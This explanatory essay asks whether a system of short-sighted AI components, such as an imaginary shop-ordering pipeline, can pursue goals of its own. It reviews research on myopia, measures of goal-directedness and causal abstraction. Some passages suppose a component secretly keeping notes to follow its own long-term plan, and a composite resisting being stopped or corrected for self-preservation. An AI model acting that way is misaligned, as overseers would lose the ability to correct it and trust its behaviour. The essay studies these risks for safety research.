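# Can a System of Short-Sighted AI Components Have Goals of Its Own?

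## What are short-sighted components, and what would it mean for the whole to have a goal?

Many AI systems split a job between several models or several copies of one model. One might write a draft while another checks it. A *composite* is the whole system, including the rules, memory and payments that connect its parts. Engineers often give each part one bounded task and score it on that task alone. A *myopic component* is a part that chooses actions only for their effect on its own current task or step and gives later results no weight.

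Interest in short-sighted components comes largely from AI safety. A system that gives the future no weight has little reason to accept a loss now for a gain later, and many of the plans that worry safety researchers depend on such a trade. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made an early version of this argument. It also noted that the user of such a system has to work out which present actions serve distant ends, and that the system will probably perform worse. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a large collection of services, which need not pursue anything beyond completing an immediate task.

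A system of short-sighted components can run for years, keep records and spend money. Can it also pursue a distant outcome, as a single agent would, when none of its components does?

### An ordering pipeline

An imaginary shop orders its stock every evening through three calls to a language model. The forecaster reads the sales log and predicts how many units of each product the shop will sell the next day. The buyer reads the forecast, the stock count and the suppliers' prices, and writes an order. The reviewer reads the order and either approves it or sends it back with a reason.

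Each part starts afresh on every call, so only what is in the shop's records carries over from Monday's call to Tuesday's. Each part also has its own score. The forecaster loses points for the gap between its prediction and actual sales. The buyer's score combines the cost of tonight's order with how well the order covers the forecast. The reviewer gains points when its verdict matches the verdict of the shop's manager, who checks a sample of orders by hand. None of the scores measures next year's profit or which products the shop should stock in the long run.

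A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. The forecaster, buyer and reviewer each have one. Their *joint policy* is the combined rule that turns records and prices into orders to suppliers. A question about the pipeline's goal is a question about this joint policy.

### What "myopic" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a part can have one of them without the others.

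One property belongs to training. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score, called a reward, and training strengthens whatever raised the score. Ordinarily, the quantity to maximise at step $i$ includes later rewards as well:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines myopic optimisation as the case where only the immediate reward $r_i$ counts, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. Suppose a supplier offers the shop a bulk deal that saves 10 dollars tonight but adds 15 dollars of storage costs tomorrow. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the deal is worth 10 − 0.9 × 15, or −3.5, so training discourages it. With $\gamma$ at 0, the deal is worth 10, so training encourages it.

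Such training removes the reward for setting up later gains, but it does not guarantee that the trained system ignores the future. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models that learn to predict one word-piece at a time still produce coherent paragraphs, so a policy can look further ahead than its training signal covers. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that the training goal of such models is not short-sighted, since training improves accuracy over the whole sequence and the models do think ahead. The essay accepts that they are consequence-blind, meaning that the training text stays the same whatever the model does, but this stops being true once models train on text that AI systems wrote.

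A component can lack memory and still look far ahead. A chess program that starts from scratch at every move may search twenty moves deep each time. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memoryless policies, such as a thermostat's, which map the present observation straight to an action, from stateful ones, which act on a stored summary of the situation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats persistence as one of four marks of an agentic system and contrasts it with stateless services, which carry nothing over from one request to the next. A composite can have memory even if its parts have none, as the shop does through its sales log.

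The remaining property concerns the part's goal. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A part is myopic in this sense if its utility function depends only on its own current output. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "reward" for what an agent receives from the training environment and "utility" for what the agent internally maximises, and warns that short-sighted training may fail to produce short-sighted cognition. Its test case is a button that gives a reward of +1 in the current episode (one self-contained run of a task) and −10 in the next. An agent that maximises only the current episode's reward should press the button, but an agent could also have the equally short-sighted goal of leaving it alone. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that a part is myopic is not enough to show that it is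 safe.

*Non-myopia stories* calls a model myopic if it cares only about the current training episode, so a model whose episodes last a month can plan for the whole month and still count as myopic. The definition at the start of this section is stricter, since it stops at the current task or step. It also concerns how the part chooses, and training and memory are evidence of that, though sometimes weak evidence. The three parts of the ordering pipeline are myopic in all of these senses by stipulation, which makes them the hardest case for anyone who thinks the whole could have a goal.

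### Forms of composite

In a *pipeline*, parts work in a fixed order and each passes its output to the next. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an example at Anthropic, where AI agents were given the task of writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. For each statement, an agent wrote a proof in the programming language Lean, Lean's tools built and checked it, the agent submitted it to a shared repository, and a grader checked it there.

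The same project was also a *hierarchy*, in which one part divides the work and others carry it out. The operators told one lead agent to split the problem and assign the pieces, and told 999 helpers to expect work from the lead. A shared database held claimed tasks, notes and finished work, and the team completed the proof in 28.7 hours. The project is only an example of a hierarchy, not of short-sighted components, because the agents could work through many steps and read one another's notes, which made them far less short-sighted than the shop's forecaster.

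A *service network* has no fixed order and no single part in charge. Its parts call on one another as needed, sometimes for payment, and may belong to different owners. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), shared communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent allow one agent to find and use another's skills. Small networks of this kind already exist. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents add to one group order, each acting for its own user.

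The forms differ in how much the parts need to know about one another. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with goals of their own. The parts of the shop's pipeline all treat each other as tools, so if the pipeline has a goal, negotiation between its parts cannot explain it.

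### Where a goal might lie

A system can have an ability that none of its components has without having a goal of its own. Tomašev and colleagues describe a team of agents that writes a financial report. One agent asks other agents for company filings, the figures in them and an analysis of the trends, then assembles the results. No member could do this alone, but the team writes the report only because somebody asked for one.

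*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ascribes goals only where doing so helps to predict behaviour. Modelling a single termite as having the goal of building a mound would be odd, but ascribing that goal to the colony may predict its behaviour very well. A *system-level goal* is therefore an outcome that the whole system pursues through the joint behaviour of its parts, whether or not any part or operator aims at it. The prediction must have some content. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything counts as an agent if its utility function may give every outcome the same number, and that such a description predicts nothing.

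Now suppose the shop's range shrinks over a year from two hundred products to forty, all of them steady sellers. This could have four quite different explanations.

The goal may lie in the operator's instructions, perhaps because the owner wrote "simplify the range" into the buyer's prompt. This is an *assigned goal*, an outcome that an operator has written into the composite's instructions or scoring. The Fermat team's assigned goal was a list of sixty statements that included the theorem itself. Some of the push to continue also came from outside, since the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going. The AI Village, a long-running project observed in Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026), likewise sets its 27 agents goals for one to three weeks at a time. An operator can also supply foresight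 through the scoring. In the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, the system maximises only its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the foresight comes from the overseer. Composites with assigned goals can be very good at finding ways to reach them. Miehling and colleagues call this autonomy in means and distinguish it from autonomy in ends.

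The goal may instead belong to one part that is not myopic. Perhaps the reviewer has been leaving notes for itself in the order file and rejecting new products to follow a plan for the year. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a larger version of this possibility in *Comments on CAIS*, a reply to Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services". New tasks require combining the narrow services, and an overseer service that did this would probably need very long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If the overseer had a goal, it could use all the other services to reach it. That would be a serious problem but a familiar one, with no puzzle about how the whole could have a goal, because the system would be an ordinary agent with many tools.

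The goal may instead lie in the connections between the parts. Suppose the forecaster makes low, cautious predictions for erratic products. The buyer then orders few of them, the shelf is often empty, the log records few sales, and the next forecast is lower still. The range of products shrinks, although no instruction or part refers to its size. This may only be drift, which is not a goal. There would be stronger evidence of a goal if the manager put the erratic products back and the pipeline removed them again by another route, such as the reviewer's rejections. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a hypothetical example in which moderation bots on a social network, each built only to raise engagement or filter unwanted posts, together shift users' political views. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the general worry that simpler agents could inadvertently form a collective agent with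 goals distinct from those of any member. Only a goal of this kind is the system's own in the disputed sense.

Finally, there may be no single goal behind the changes. Perhaps two suppliers closed, a cold summer ruined garden furniture sales, and the forecaster had a fault in March. These events explain each change separately, and assuming a goal would explain nothing more. Such a composite is an *assembly*, meaning that its behaviour is easier to predict from its parts than from any single goal.

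### Why the answer matters

A *correction* is an outside intervention that stops the composite, replaces a part of it or changes its aim. Which correction works depends on where the goal is. If the goal is in an instruction, the owner can rewrite it. If it is in a reviewer that has been making plans, the owner can replace the reviewer. If it is in the connections, a new forecaster with the same scoring and the same log may bring back the old pattern. An agent that pursues an outcome may also have a reason to avoid being stopped, since it cannot bring about the outcome once stopped. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises the possibility that self-preservation could be useful to a collective even where it is not useful to any single member.

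Testing the forecaster, the buyer and the reviewer one at a time would miss this, because each would look like a narrow program doing its job. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same point about traffic, where a self-driving car can meet all its own safety requirements and still make things worse for the vehicles around it. Experimental support comes from NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, which reported on populations of language-model agents that met in random pairs and earned a reward for picking the same word. Each agent saw only its own recent encounters. Some populations settled on the word that their members disfavoured when asked alone. This shows that tests of single agents can point to the opposite of what the group will do. It does not show that a collective agent existed, because a shared word is a convention and falls well short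 of a goal.

Drexler thinks it would be strange to expect a set of bounded services to necessarily or naturally become one agent that maximises a utility function. Ngo, in *Comments on CAIS*, expects such a system to behave much more like an agent with an open-ended goal than Drexler expects.

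## What tests show that a whole system is pursuing an outcome?

Suppose the shop's owner looks into the shrinking range and rules out the easy explanations. The prompts do not mention the size of the range, the reviewer has left itself no notes, and no supplier has closed. That leaves two explanations that fit the year's records. Either the pipeline as a whole is pursuing a small range, or the range is shrinking as a side effect of cautious forecasts.

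Researchers have proposed several ways to tell such cases apart. An observer can check whether a goal predicts the system's behaviour, whether the behaviour changes when its effects change, and whether the outcome returns after a disturbance. A formula can also score a system's *goal-directedness*, meaning how well the assumption that it pursues some outcome predicts what it does, even when circumstances change.

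At the end of each month, the shop's software drops any product with erratic sales that the pipeline skipped that month and keeps those that the pipeline ordered. This rule doesn't affect the score that the forecaster, buyer or reviewer receives for tonight's work, so a part that works only for its own score will ignore it.

### Does a goal predict what the system does?

Dennett bases his account of goals on prediction. The best way to predict a falling stone's behavior is to take the physical stance, which means working from the laws of physics and the stone's make-up. A game-playing computer is usually easier to predict from the intentional stance, which Dennett describes as "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires.

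*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses when a system is better described by a goal than by a mechanism. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it falls along a parabola, so the goal adds nothing to the physics. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that picks a move from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A purely reactive system can therefore be easiest to predict from a goal, so the pipeline could have a goal even if its parts never look ahead.

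Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An *agent* hypothesis is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for it. Each hypothesis gives some probability to the behaviour that the observer saw. Let $M_d$ be the weighted average of these probabilities over all the device hypotheses, and $M_g$ the average over all the agent hypotheses. For an observer who starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

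$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and on what was in the cell ahead. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

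When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored 18.0 and the agent explanation 37.5, where a lower score means a better fit. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation scored 11.3 and the device explanation 18.2, which puts the odds that it was an agent at more than 900 to 1. The test still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. When it walked along the walls, which can look purposeful, a simple rule about turning at walls predicted its path much better than any of the four goals did.

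Another run shows that the result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. Agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 on this path, worse than the devices' 64.5. Agents that could occasionally switch goals scored 30.3 on the same path, so adding them to the observer's list made an agent the better explanation.

In the shop, the device hypothesis is that the forecaster predicts low sales for erratic products, the buyer follows the forecast and the reviewer approves. The agent hypothesis is that the pipeline places whatever orders will keep the range small. The past year's orders are highly probable under both hypotheses, so the probability of each stays near its starting value of 50%.

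The owner can learn more from a case where the two hypotheses predict different results. Suppose the manager adds ten new products by hand and they sell steadily for a month. The device hypothesis predicts that the pipeline will keep ordering them, because the log shows steady sales, while the agent hypothesis predicts that it will find some way to get rid of them or ten other products.

### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

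A goal can also predict the behaviour of something that isn't pursuing it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves as if its goal were to minimise the flow of water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

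Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn of the change, it will start going left. This condition is needed because even a real agent cannot adapt to a change it has no way of noticing.

The floor is also icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and lands on the opposite side. If it slipped most of the time, it would do better to set off away from the cheese. But if getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse landed, the mouse would stop responding to the ice. This shows that its position matters only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues remove links like the one between position and cheese to separate what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means.

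The pipeline's owner can reverse the month-end rule, so that the software drops the erratic products the pipeline ordered and keeps those it skipped. The new rule should appear in the records that the parts read, and the owner should wait a few months. The change does not affect what tonight's order costs or how well it covers the forecast, so a buyer that works only for its own score will keep skipping erratic products, which will now stay on the list. But if the pipeline starts ordering erratic products that the forecast does not call for, even though this lowers the buyer's score, and the product range keeps shrinking, that would be hard to explain without a goal at the level of the whole system.

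The choice of intervention matters. If the owner had swapped the codes for "buy" and "skip" on the order form, the buyer would have had to adapt to protect its own score. The pipeline would have passed the test, but the result would have been evidence of the buyer's goal alone.

It may seem odd that the test's result can also depend on whether the system includes the process that created it. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Similarly, a trained policy that has stopped learning generally fails alone but passes together with its training. A pipeline with fixed prompts might also fail alone but pass when the system includes a contractor who rewrites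 the prompts every quarter.

### Does the outcome come back after a disturbance?

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* in physical terms, without assuming that any part of it is an agent. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

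One example of an optimising system is a short program that computes the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at the right answer. Another is a team of builders shut in a closed site with food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders put up new ones the next day. Flint treats the builders and the materials as a single system, which suits a composite well because nobody has to decide first which part does the steering. A satellite is not an optimising system by this test, because it does not tend to return to its old orbit after a push.

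To apply the test, the manager puts thirty erratic products back on the shelves. If they are gone again within a few months, the pipeline has recovered from that disturbance. How it recovers also matters. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, unless a barrier across the slope stops it. Flint adds a robot that has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom and can lift it over the barrier. The owner can create such a barrier for the pipeline by replacing the cautious forecaster with one that isn't. If the range now stays wide, the pipeline was like the ball alone. If the reviewer starts rejecting erratic products and the range shrinks anyway, the pipeline is more like the ball with the robot.

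Flint also considers how easily a small change can give a system a new target. Altering a few memory cells can send a robot to a different place, but no small change will make a ball roll to a different valley. The shop's owner could look for a small edit to the records that makes the pipeline work just as persistently towards a wide range. Finding one would suggest that the pipeline has something like a stored target, but the pipeline could pursue an outcome without one, as a tree does when it grows reliably upwards.

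The pipeline can pass this test without being an agent. Flint's class of optimising systems is wider than the class of goal-directed agents and includes trees and balls in valleys, though it is narrower than Drexler's class of AI services.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on Dennett's idea. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, the score is

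$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{D} \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|} \right) \right]$$

Here $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over what the system actually does. The set $\Pi_U$ contains model policies for a system that pursues $U$ with more or less skill. For each achievable average utility, the set contains the most random policy that achieves that utility, so the model assumes nothing else about the system. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy measures randomness.

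When there is only one decision, each model policy chooses option $d$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d]}$, where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d]$ is the average utility of that option and $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. At $\beta = 0$ the policy picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more reliably.

Consider one erratic product in one month. The pipeline can order it or skip it, and under the original rule skipping makes it leave the range. Let $U$ be +1 if the product leaves and −1 if it stays, and suppose the pipeline skips 90% of the time. The model that fits best has $\beta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1, and also skips 90% of the time. The score is

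$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.325 + 0.693 \approx 0.37$$

The score is in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A pipeline that always skipped would score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A success rate of 90% scores only about half the maximum. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

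Now the owner reverses the rule, so that ordering takes the product off the list. Suppose one pipeline adapts and gets the product off the list 85% of the time. Its score is $0.85 \ln 0.85 + 0.15 \ln 0.15 + \ln 2$, or about 0.27. Another pipeline carries on as before and now succeeds only 10% of the time.

The published formula gives this second pipeline a score of 0.37, higher than the pipeline that adapted, because $\beta$ can be negative, which describes a system that avoids the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues treat reliable avoidance as just as goal-directed as reliable pursuit, because neither is likely to be an accident. That is reasonable for some purposes but not for the owner's question. If $\beta$ must be zero or more, the best model of the second pipeline is a coin toss, and the pipeline scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to put a minus sign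 on the score of any system that does worse than chance. This pipeline would then score −0.37.

With $\beta$ kept at zero or above, the scores for two possible goals are as follows.

| Possible goal | Before the reversal | After, if the pipeline carries on | After, if the pipeline adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product leaves the range | 0.37 | 0 | 0.27 |
| The pipeline sends no order | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |

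Before the reversal, no amount of data could have distinguished between these goals, because skipping a product always made it leave. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it was measured, and they suggest that measuring again after an intervention might help.

The score adds up over decisions, so its maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 20.8 for thirty such choices. A composite can therefore outscore each of its parts simply by making more decisions. A fair comparison would divide each score by its maximum.

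Scores are also lower when the goal is easier to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid world with a cliff, wind and a goal area. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but between 16 and 19 when the goal area extended three or four squares along each of two sides. Many policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weak evidence that a system is aiming at it. By the same reasoning, "the shop receives some stock" would be a poor candidate for the pipeline's goal, even though the pipeline achieves it every week.

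One of their theorems is especially useful for detecting distant goals. Suppose a decision can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer state. If the measure considers every possible utility function over each, the system scores at least as high for the nearer state as for the distant outcome. For example, tonight's orders can affect next year's range only through tomorrow's stock, contracts and records. A pipeline directed at next year's range must therefore also appear directed at tomorrow's state, so the owner can look for evidence without waiting a year. But appearing directed at tomorrow's state doesn't show that the pipeline is directed at next year's range, because it may be directed only at tomorrow's state.

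To compute the score, the owner would have to try different policies and see what they lead to, which a sales log alone doesn't show. This probably means building a simulated shop.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

All of these tests need some protection against trivial goals. The simplest trivial goal is a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number. Every action is then optimal, so a year of shrinking, a year of growth and a year of random orders would all qualify.

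The formula correctly gives a constant utility function a score of 0. Every policy achieves the same average utility, so the set of model policies contains only the most random one, which predicts no better than chance. The score is also 0 for any outcome that the system cannot affect, such as the weather in the shop's case.

A goal can also be trivial because it fits past behavior too closely. For example, the goal of placing exactly the orders in last year's log fits the pipeline's past behavior perfectly but doesn't predict what it will order tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the utility function may refer to the system's own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the world, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

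*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the formula from MacDermott and colleagues gives this mouse a score of 0, but they object that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviour there comes out as equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a grid without cheese offers no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

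### When the tests disagree

Suppose a pipeline's prompts never change, and its product range shrinks only because cautious forecasts leave shelves empty and empty shelves make the next forecasts more cautious. The owner tries all the tests on this pipeline.

The prediction test on past orders is a tie. The recovery test is clearly positive, because erratic products disappear again within a few months whenever the manager restores them. The adaptation test is clearly negative, because the pipeline keeps skipping under the reversed rule and the products stay. The score for a small range is 0.37 before the reversal and 0 afterwards.

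These results are consistent. The product range tends to return to the same state after a change, but the pipeline does nothing to reach that state once the usual route is closed. A ball in a valley would produce the same results. The owner can expect restored products to disappear again, but has no reason to expect the pipeline to find a way around a new rule.

Flint observes that a robot moving a vase may cope with many disturbances to the vase but very few to itself. A composite can have the same weakness. For example, a pipeline might adapt smoothly to a new stock rule but stop working when someone deletes the sales log.

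Kenton and colleagues criticise the approach of Orseau and colleagues because it considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They also object that the approach can reveal little about a system with very few options, because every policy then has a short description. Both criticisms apply to a pipeline that can only order or skip. Passing a well-designed adaptation test is the strongest evidence of the four that the whole system has a goal, because it rules out both accident and the parts' own scores as explanations. Failing is weaker evidence against such a goal, because the parts may never have received information about the change.

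### Is the goal in the system or in the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. Their main argument is that the same behavior can fit several goals, depending on how finely one specifies them. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. Likewise, the shop's records for the year fit "a small range", "only steady sellers" and "little unsold stock".

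They also point out that systems with several decision-makers are harder to model. If two mice can each respond to the other, modeling them requires working out what each expects the other to do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The shop's owner can avoid part of this by scoring only the joint policy, which doesn't require modeling how the forecaster, buyer and reviewer respond to one another. The difficulty would return if suppliers changed their prices in response to the pipeline.

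Looking inside the parts may not show whether the whole system is pursuing an outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The classifier did no better than chance. They accept that a different classifier might have succeeded. But a goal that lies in the connections between parts would be even harder to find this way, because no single part has to contain it.

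*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of choices the observer has already made. The paper defines an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal, and it claims that each of these properties depends on such a choice. An observer can treat a person holding a stick as one system or two, and can treat a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A fixed policy looks adaptive to an observer who counts any change in output as adaptation, but rigid to one who notices that the same input always produces the same output.

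The results of these tests also depend on how the modeller describes the system. Kenton and colleagues' method requires the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules that other variables follow. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in one without them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes.

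*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) objects that this conclusion makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. The paper looks at internal workings instead and proposes that a system cannot be an agent unless its own past activity changes how it transforms information. A pipeline with a log and fixed prompts would probably fail this condition, while one that rewrote its own prompts might meet it. The paper also notes that boundaries are unclear where one system operates inside another, so the owner would still have to decide whether the prompts belong to the pipeline.

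A better reply is that descriptions do depend on a choice of frame, but some are still better than others. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, and people still measure it and get it wrong. Once the owner has chosen a boundary and an outcome, it is a matter of fact whether reversing the month-end rule makes the pipeline start ordering erratic products.

Interventions can also distinguish between goals that explain a system's past behavior equally well. Suppose a supplier offers to take back all unsold stock for free. A pipeline that aims to keep unsold stock low would no longer need to avoid products with erratic sales, but one that aims to keep its product range small still would.

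The critics do not rule out this reply. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a principle for choosing a frame, though they are unsure which principles are defensible. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. Tests of this kind still cannot distinguish between two goals that predict the same response to every intervention anyone can carry out.

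### Where does the composite end?

Whether a composite system passes a test can depend on where its boundary is drawn. The narrowest boundary around the shop's pipeline contains only the three calls to the language model. This system has no memory, and much of the loop that shrinks the range runs outside it. If the boundary also includes the sales log and the shelves, it contains the whole loop, so the system itself makes the range small again. If it also includes the contractor who rewrites the prompts, the system may pass the adaptation test as well.

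The owner should fix the boundary before the test rather than widen it until the pipeline passes, because almost any machine will pass if the boundary includes designers who would have built it differently in a different world. If the pipeline passes, the owner can hold the outermost layer fixed and run the test again. If the pipeline no longer adapts once the contractor stops rewriting the prompts, the adaptation depended on the contractor, and the goal may well be one that somebody assigned. If it still adapts, something inside the narrower boundary explains the adaptation.

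The amount of detail modelled inside the boundary also matters. Kenton and colleagues discuss the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic tries only to make its ratings match the reward that follows. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, neither of which is simply to obtain reward. A coarser model leaves out the ratings and contains one agent that acts on the world to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. They also describe a plausible-looking model in which only the critic is an agent, which leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the reward.

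The method can also merge separate agents into one. When a human and a robot share a utility function, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error, which arises because the case breaks one of the method's assumptions. So a shared goal is not enough to show that several parts form one agent.

The owner needs different models for different interventions. To predict the effect of changing the forecaster, the owner needs a model that represents the forecaster as a separate part. A model that gives the whole pipeline a single goal may better predict how the range will respond to a new stock rule, if the pipeline has passed the adaptation test. The two models are compatible as long as the simpler one correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed one. The theory of causal abstraction defines this condition precisely.

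## When does a set of interacting agents count formally as one agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues presented a formal answer at the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in April 2026. They count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, which replaces the group with one rational agent, still correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes. Their account combines causal abstraction with *causal games*, which are causal models with several decision-makers.

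### When a simpler model is good enough

A litre of gas contains about 10²² particles, but an engineer can predict the effect of heating it from its temperature and pressure alone. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with a simplification that failed. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments contradicted one another. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, with HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so a model that contains only the total cannot predict a diet's effect.

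A simpler model needs two translations to connect it to the detailed one. The translation $\tau$ turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example the motions of particles into a temperature. The translation $\omega$ turns an intervention on the detailed system into an intervention on the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

$$\tau\left(P_{\text{detailed}}^{\,y}\right) = P_{\text{simple}}^{\,\omega(y)}$$

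for every intervention $y$ that it is meant to cover. Here $P_{\text{detailed}}^{\,y}$ is the probability distribution over outcomes in the detailed model after the intervention. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the equation as two routes to the same place. One can intervene on the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify the intervention and carry it out in the simple model.

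Whether a group-level model is adequate depends on which interventions are allowed. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign has run one, both or neither of its two adverts. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group are equally likely to be swayed by a given advert. A model that contains only the three group totals correctly predicts the effect of the adverts. But if someone can directly change the vote of voter number 3, it is unclear which change to a group total would correspond to that intervention.

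### Causal games

In a causal model, each variable gets its value from the variables whose arrows point to it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) turns such a model into a game by adding payoffs and decisions. A decision is a variable with no fixed rule for its value until an agent chooses one.

Suppose a supplier sets a price, a shop sees it and places an order, and the price and order together determine each side's profit. The supplier's best pricing policy depends on how the shop responds to prices, and the shop's best ordering policy depends on the prices it can expect. Hammond and colleagues represent these policies as separate variables with arrows between them, and do the same for the rules of the environment, such as the rule that determines profit from the price and order. These policies and rules are all mechanisms, as in the method of Kenton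 and colleagues.

Mechanisms let us distinguish between interventions that look alike. If a clerk mistypes tonight's price, the price changes but both policies stay the same. Kenton and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention. A permanent price cap announced by the government is a pre-policy intervention. Both sides can choose new policies in response to the cap, so only the cap reveals whether the shop would adapt.

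### One agent in place of several

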